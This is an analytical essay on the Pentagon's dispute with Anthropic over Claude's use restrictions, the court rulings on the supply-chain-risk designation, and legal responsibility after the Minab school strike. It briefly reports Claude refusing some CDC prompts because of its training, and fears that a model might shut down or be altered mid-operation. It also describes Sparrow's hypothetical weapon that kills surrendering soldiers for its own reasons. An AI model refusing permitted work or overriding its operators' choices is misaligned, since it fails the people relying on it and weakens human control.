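Replacing a system takes much longer when a whole force has built its work around one supplier. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven when the Pentagon and the company fell out over who could restrict Claude's use. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

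On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or declare Claude essential to national security and compel the company to supply it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and his chief information officer then ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

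That period would have ended in early September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the last classified work was still due to move. Withdrawing one model was thus taking about seven months, under direct orders from the president and while staffs were using the model in a war.

The Pentagon's democratic argument is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how a country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case, argues that a supplier able to withhold, change or set conditions on important technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said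 Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A staff with only a few minutes to act could not depend on that call.

Anthropic said it knew how its model failed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, the weapons restriction resembles an aircraft maker's speed limit, and a customer who dislikes it can buy a different aircraft. The comparison fits the surveillance restriction less well, because it also concerns what a government ought to do.

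The evidence about remote interference favours Anthropic. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see what staff asked it. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

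A model can still refuse a request because of its training, with no action by the supplier. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's prompts. Military testers can look for such refusals in advance by trying the requests that staff would make in war. A supplier can also decline to provide the next version, which leaves the old one working but increasingly outdated.

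A headquarters can treat a restriction it knows about beforehand much like a national caveat on an ally's troops, recording it in the order and giving the forbidden task to something else. If Michael's account is right, the real-time call would have been far harder to plan around, because nobody could have known the answer until the operation was under way.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but objected to the penalties,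 which included a government-wide ban and an order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic. A week later, Michael said the company was still a designated risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The passage at issue in the second law, which dates from 2018, covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation, and does not use the word "adversary". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by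 CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority read those verbs as requiring no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive, hostile acts and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The rulings conflict in their reasoning, but both can stand because they apply different laws. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems without forcing contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

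On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former US officials backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the government's favor.

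A headquarters has to plan for losing a supplier suddenly, because the government can ban the company or the company can withdraw. Claude cannot be updated like ordinary software, so a new version replaces the whole model and needs its own tests. If those tests take 90 days and the contract guarantees 30 days' notice, the staff could spend 60 days working by hand. The headquarters can avoid most of that gap by keeping a second supplier's model approved for the few tasks essential to the campaign and using it for them one day a week. This means paying for two sets of tests and training staff on two tools.

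## Establishing who is responsible after a failure

After a wrong strike, a headquarters can pause the software behind it within minutes, but finding out who is responsible takes months or years. Investigators trace the decision back through the officers who approved the strike, checked the target and supplied the data. Lawyers then decide whether each person's failure was a crime, a breach of duty or an honest mistake. Both groups can make little progress if the headquarters kept no record of who saw which warning.

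### Command responsibility

International criminal law can convict commanders for crimes their subordinates committed. In December 1991, Yugoslav forces under General Pavle Strugar shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal did not find that he had ordered the shelling, but in 2005 they convicted him of failing to stop it and failing to punish the people who did it. In such a case, prosecutors have to prove that:

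- a subordinate committed a crime, as the gunners did in Dubrovnik by attacking civilians and historic buildings;
- the accused was that person's superior and had effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crime;
- the superior knew about the crime or had reason to know;
- the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Courts differ on what commanders must have known to be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes. At the Yugoslavia tribunal, commanders had reason to know of crimes if information they already held should have made them inquire further. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is stricter and covers military commanders who "should have known". In 2009, judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba read those words as a duty to find out. Civilian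 superiors are harder to convict because they must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security's analysis of the Minab school strike applies this civilian test to commanders, which makes them look harder to convict than they are.

Bemba's case also shows how a distant commander can be acquitted on the last element. The court convicted him in 2016 of crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not sufficiently considered the limits on what he could do from another country. A theatre commander could make a similar argument about software that another agency runs.

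### When the failing party is software

The first element of command responsibility is a crime by a subordinate. A crime requires a guilty mind, which a program does not have in law. If a program mistakes a clinic for a barracks, the commander therefore has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The doctrine also fails to cover many purely human errors, because an analyst who makes an honest mistake lacks a guilty mind too.

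Some of the other elements apply more easily than others. A commander may control an uncrewed patrol boat more completely than a platoon, at least until the link fails or someone updates the software. The knowledge element is harder to apply, because a commander usually knows only a program's error rate. Knowing that 2% of attacks will probably go wrong is different from knowing that certain soldiers are about to shoot prisoners. A commander can prevent further errors by pausing the program but cannot meaningfully punish it.

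A commander who releases loitering munitions over a road has used a weapon. Courts could extend command responsibility to such cases by treating the machine as a subordinate, but it would be odd to charge the commander only with failing to restrain it. The table compares command responsibility with more direct ways to assign responsibility.

| Route | Who answers | What someone has to prove | Main weakness |
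|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime, control, knowledge and failure to act | Software and honest mistakes fall outside it |
| Direct criminal liability | Whoever planned or ordered the attack | Intent, or in some courts recklessness | Carelessness is not enough |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A duty, and neglect of it | Light penalties; civilians and companies mostly fall outside it |
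| State responsibility | The government | Its forces broke international law | No individual pays, and few courts can hear the case |

In practice, strikes on the wrong target have mostly led to discipline and payments. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The crew mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but court-martialled none of them because it considered the attack unintentional. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

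State responsibility suits software failures best because it doesn't require proof of what any individual was thinking. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no person committed a crime. This would compensate victims and give governments a reason to test more carefully. But it would do little to change a commander's behaviour if the payment affected neither their budget nor their career.

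### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that there may be nobody to fairly blame for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 when writing about civilian machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and influence it. A machine that keeps learning acts on rules it acquired after leaving the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. On this view, neither is fully responsible, yet society goes on using such machines.

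Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own and not because of a malfunction. His argument runs as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths a weapon causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because they could not foresee the weapon's choices. If they warned the buyer about its limits, the buyer accepted the risk.
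3. The commander cannot, because the weapon chose the target and the orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Critics mostly attack the third premise. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, among others, replied in 2013 that a human who does not control an engagement can still be responsible for it, because a human decided to use the weapon there. An artillery commander cannot predict where each shell will land but still answers for firing into a town. Likewise, a commander who approves 12 attacks knowing the munitions' error rate has accepted the risk of a wrong strike and can fairly be asked to defend that choice.

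Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon's choices depend less on the orders. He is right about failures that careful testers had no reason to expect, because the commander took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. But armies already accept some deaths that are nobody's fault, such as those from a hidden flaw in a shell, so the first premise may be too strict. The remaining responsibility gap depends on how well people can predict the system. It should be small for a munition whose software is frozen after testing and larger for an agent that accumulates memory, which is closer to the machines Matthias had in mind.

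Institutions can also assign responsibility in advance. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a senior officer could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon as a condition of the post. Navies already do something similar. In June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan while its captain, Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. Seven sailors died. The US Navy removed Benson from command that August, but dropped the criminal case against him in 2019. An officer can accept in advance the risk of losing a command, but that acceptance does not establish the guilty mind required for a criminal conviction.

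Without an arrangement of this kind, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She drew the idea from case studies including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems they were using. A 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, fits the same pattern. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

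Elish's cases cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly, and operators sometimes deserve the blame. But headquarters are at risk of blaming them unfairly because the last step in so many safeguards is one officer at a screen. If a duty officer approves a wrong strike after 20 seconds, the approval carries that officer's name, but usually not the name of whoever decided that one person should review 400 strikes a day.

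### Who owed what at Minab

No weapon chose its own target in the strike on the school in Minab. Several people each controlled part of the decision, so responsibility was divided among them. The table lists the main duties, along with failures described in press reports. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

| Who | Duty | Reported failure | Likely legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner: the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Keep the entry current | The entry still described the school as part of a naval base | Discipline, if investigators can trace the lapse to a person |
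| Target reviewers: staff and lawyers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) | Verify the target against current sources | They built coordinates from DIA data without checking recent imagery | A charge of dereliction of duty |
| Approving commander | Refuse or delay an unverified target | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the data were old | Dereliction; a war crime only on stronger evidence of intent or recklessness |
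| Suppliers of the software | Meet the contract and disclose known weaknesses | None established | Contract penalties at most |

The DIA's legal duty is the least clear, because the duty to verify falls on people who plan or decide upon an attack, and someone who maintains a database arguably does neither. This does not excuse commanders. Natali Gbele notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that a review of NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. Gbele also reports that when DIA data are out of date, officers are expected to consult imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

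Gbele would extend the duty to verify targets to the AI tool, so commanders would also have to assess the tool's reliability. This is a sensible reading, because a tool that filters the evidence affects whether a reviewer can notice a mistake. The wider duty might have changed little at Minab, because even a perfectly reliable tool would have passed on the old description of the building unless it also checked the description's age.

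Just Security considers Article 92 of the American military's criminal code a more promising charge against the reviewers than any war crime. A prosecutor would have to show that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school. However, the maximum sentence is about two years even when somebody dies, and the article covers only uniformed personnel, so it probably would not apply to a civilian at the DIA. The lawyers have a better defence than the targeting officers, because they would not have been able to see the mistake from the outdated entry. Just Security takes this as a sign of a systemic failure.

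### Where the lawyers disagree

All the analysts discussed here conclude that the strike broke, or very probably broke, the law of war. The school was a civilian building, and reviewers could have learned this from public sources. The American government applies a more forgiving test, under which a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military satisfies the duty of distinction. Since the building had been a school for about a decade, the dispute would be over whether such a belief was reasonable.

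Just Security and Marta Bo disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime in the US strike on the Minab school in Iran. According to Just Security, a conviction under the Rome Statute is unlikely because the statute requires intent and knowledge, and apparently nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failure at Minab so obvious that the people responsible could hardly deny at least consciously accepting the risk.

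The disagreement is partly about which court's law applies. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute's general rule requires awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events, which is much more than awareness of a risk.

Both analyses relied on early reports and did not consider the bypassed warnings that Cohen later described. According to Common Dreams, commanders received warnings that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". This strengthens Bo's argument, but the warnings seem to have been about old data in general. Nobody has reported that commanders were warned that this building was a school.

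How much that matters is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a commander clears 300 entries marked as out of date, and 5% of such entries now describe civilian buildings. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 300 is civilian is

1 − 0.95³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.99998%

Suppose a commander clears a large batch of buildings for attack, each judged 95% likely to be a military target, and one turns out to be a school. A prosecutor would point to the decision to clear the whole batch, which made at least one wrong strike practically certain. A defence lawyer would point to the school alone, which was 95% likely to be a military target on what the commander knew. War-crimes cases usually concern one attack at a time, and the law is unclear on decisions made in batches. The question will arise more often with software that lets one officer clear hundreds of targets together.

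A UN fact-finding mission reached the strongest conclusion. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Anzalone reports in *UN Report* (2026). It also concluded that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The State Department rejected the mission's report as not credible. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the finding concerns a state, so it does not establish any officer's guilt.

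Prosecution abroad is unlikely, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. The realistic forum is an American court martial, and whether one takes place depends largely on the military that carried out the strike.

The officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March blamed human error, but by October Crust News had relayed a Bloomberg report that the unpublished investigation also blamed an "overreliance on AI". These accounts are compatible, since relying too much on a program is a human error. The difference matters little legally, because a software recommendation does not reduce an officer's duty to verify the target.

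### What suppliers answer for

Nobody has established what Claude, as part of Maven, did in the Minab strike. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets. He added that the strike had not crossed the company's limits, because "a human made that final call, not Claude." His statement answers whether the strike broke the company's rule on autonomous weapons, but not whether Claude wrote a summary that omitted a warning. Anthropic could not have checked for such an omission because it cannot see what military staff ask a deployed model.

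American law gives military suppliers strong protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. Four years later, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by families of people killed when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The families had sued both the government and the makers of the ship's combat system. The Rome Statute covers only individuals, not companies.

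There is a case for this protection, because suppliers do not choose the targets and would charge more or refuse to sell if they could be sued over every wrong strike. Bo's account also supports this case, since she says such platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag old data. If the platform itself issued the warnings before Minab, as The New Arab reports, the software worked as it should have in that respect. Bo would treat a headquarters' failure to set up the platform properly as a breach of the headquarters' own duty to take precautions.

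A supplier can contribute to a failure, for instance by letting users dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. Victims have little chance of winning in court, so the purchase contract is the best place to set out the supplier's duties. It can require the supplier to disclose test failures, report newly found defects within days, keep every version of the system that staff used in a strike, and give investigators access to those versions.

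### Named owners and a decision log

Each system needs a named owner, and responsibility is easier to trace if each data source and each approval has one too. Maven had no single owner on the day of the Minab strike. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, two Pentagon bodies had shared responsibility for it since 2022, one for satellite imagery and one for text. In March, after the war had begun, the deputy defence secretary ordered full oversight to move to one of them. There is no evidence that the split caused the strike, but it gave investigators more offices to question.

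The owner of a data source is responsible for how current the data is and receives every correction, so an analyst who notices a new wall around a building knows whom to tell. A chief of staff can test this arrangement by picking a recent strike and giving an officer one hour to find the names of the people responsible for the software, the data and the approval. Investigators would probably also be unable to identify anyone the officer could not find.

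The headquarters also needs to log each decision. Suppose it bombs a warehouse that an old file describes as an enemy fuel store, but the building has become a clinic and 22 people die. The log might contain the following.

| What the log records | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2, installed nine days earlier | Whether an update changed the ranking |
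| Data age | Newest evidence 14 months old | Whether the file was out of date |
| Warnings | "Check again before use", dismissed at 04:50 by the targeting chief along with 37 others | Who removed the warning, and whether they looked at each file |
| Options shown | Strike now; strike after dark | Whether the approver could see that waiting for a new image was possible |
| Approver and time spent | Operations director, 40 seconds | Who decided, and how closely they could have looked |
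| Workload | 60 files in 40 minutes | Whether anybody had time to check |

The workload entry protects against the problem Elish describes by showing investigators that the officer had 60 approvals scheduled before dawn. They can then ask who set that schedule, rather than attributing the 40-second approval only to the officer's carelessness.

Such records need little storage. If each entry takes 20 megabytes, including the image on the screen, 13,000 strikes need 260 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Protecting the records from alteration is also fairly easy. The software adds to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it, so changing one entry changes every later code. If another agency receives the latest code each night, nobody can later change that day's entries without detection. Bo suggests blockchain-based audit trails, which work on the same principle,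 but several parties hold copies. None of these methods can show that an entry was true when it was recorded.

### What the log would settle

In the clinic case, the operations director says he saw no warning, the targeting chief says the system displayed one, and the supplier says its software worked. The log shows that all three are right. The system displayed the warning, but the targeting chief dismissed it before the director opened the file. Without the log, investigators would probably have blamed the director, who gave the final approval.

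Investigators cannot tell from the log why the targeting chief dismissed 38 warnings together. She may have checked the sites the evening before on another system, or the director may have told her in the corridor to clear the list by five. If he did, much of the responsibility is his, but only witnesses can establish that. A viewing time of 40 seconds does not prove that the director barely looked at the file, because he may have studied a printed copy beforehand. An officer who knows that the log records viewing time may also leave a file open without reading it.

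A pattern in the log is harder to explain away than a single entry. If the targeting chief dismissed 400 warnings that week and opened a newer image for only five of them, a court could reasonably infer that she habitually ignored warnings. If she normally checked each one but dismissed the warning about this clinic unchecked on the last night of a long week, that looks like an honest mistake. Judges can get these facts from the log, but they still have to decide what was feasible before dawn with the staff available.

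A log of this kind would settle several disputes about Minab. It would show who bypassed the warnings and whether they did so file by file. It would also show whether anyone reassessed the target between the missiles that hit the compound or whether planners had programmed them all in advance, a question raised in Just Security. It would not have contained the analyst's 2019 note about the school, which was in a separate tool, so an investigator who read only the log would conclude that nobody in the American government had noticed the change.

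Someone independent also has to be able to read the log. Researchers who interviewed military personnel report in Just Security that signals from senior commanders can shape the scope and outcome of an investigation. Cohen describes a recent example of such a signal. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted the president by assessing that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. A headquarters can reduce the risk of such influence by sending a copy of each day's log to an inspector outside its chain of command.

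Commanders who are still launching strikes cannot wait for a verdict to learn what went wrong. The US Air Force handles this problem after a crash by running two investigations. In one, investigators look for causes and promise witnesses that they will not use their statements to punish them. The other collects evidence that courts and the public can use. After a wrong strike, a headquarters could do the same and give its targeting staff the first findings within days. Because the first investigation keeps statements confidential, a witness's most candid account may never reach a court. Both investigations could still use the log.
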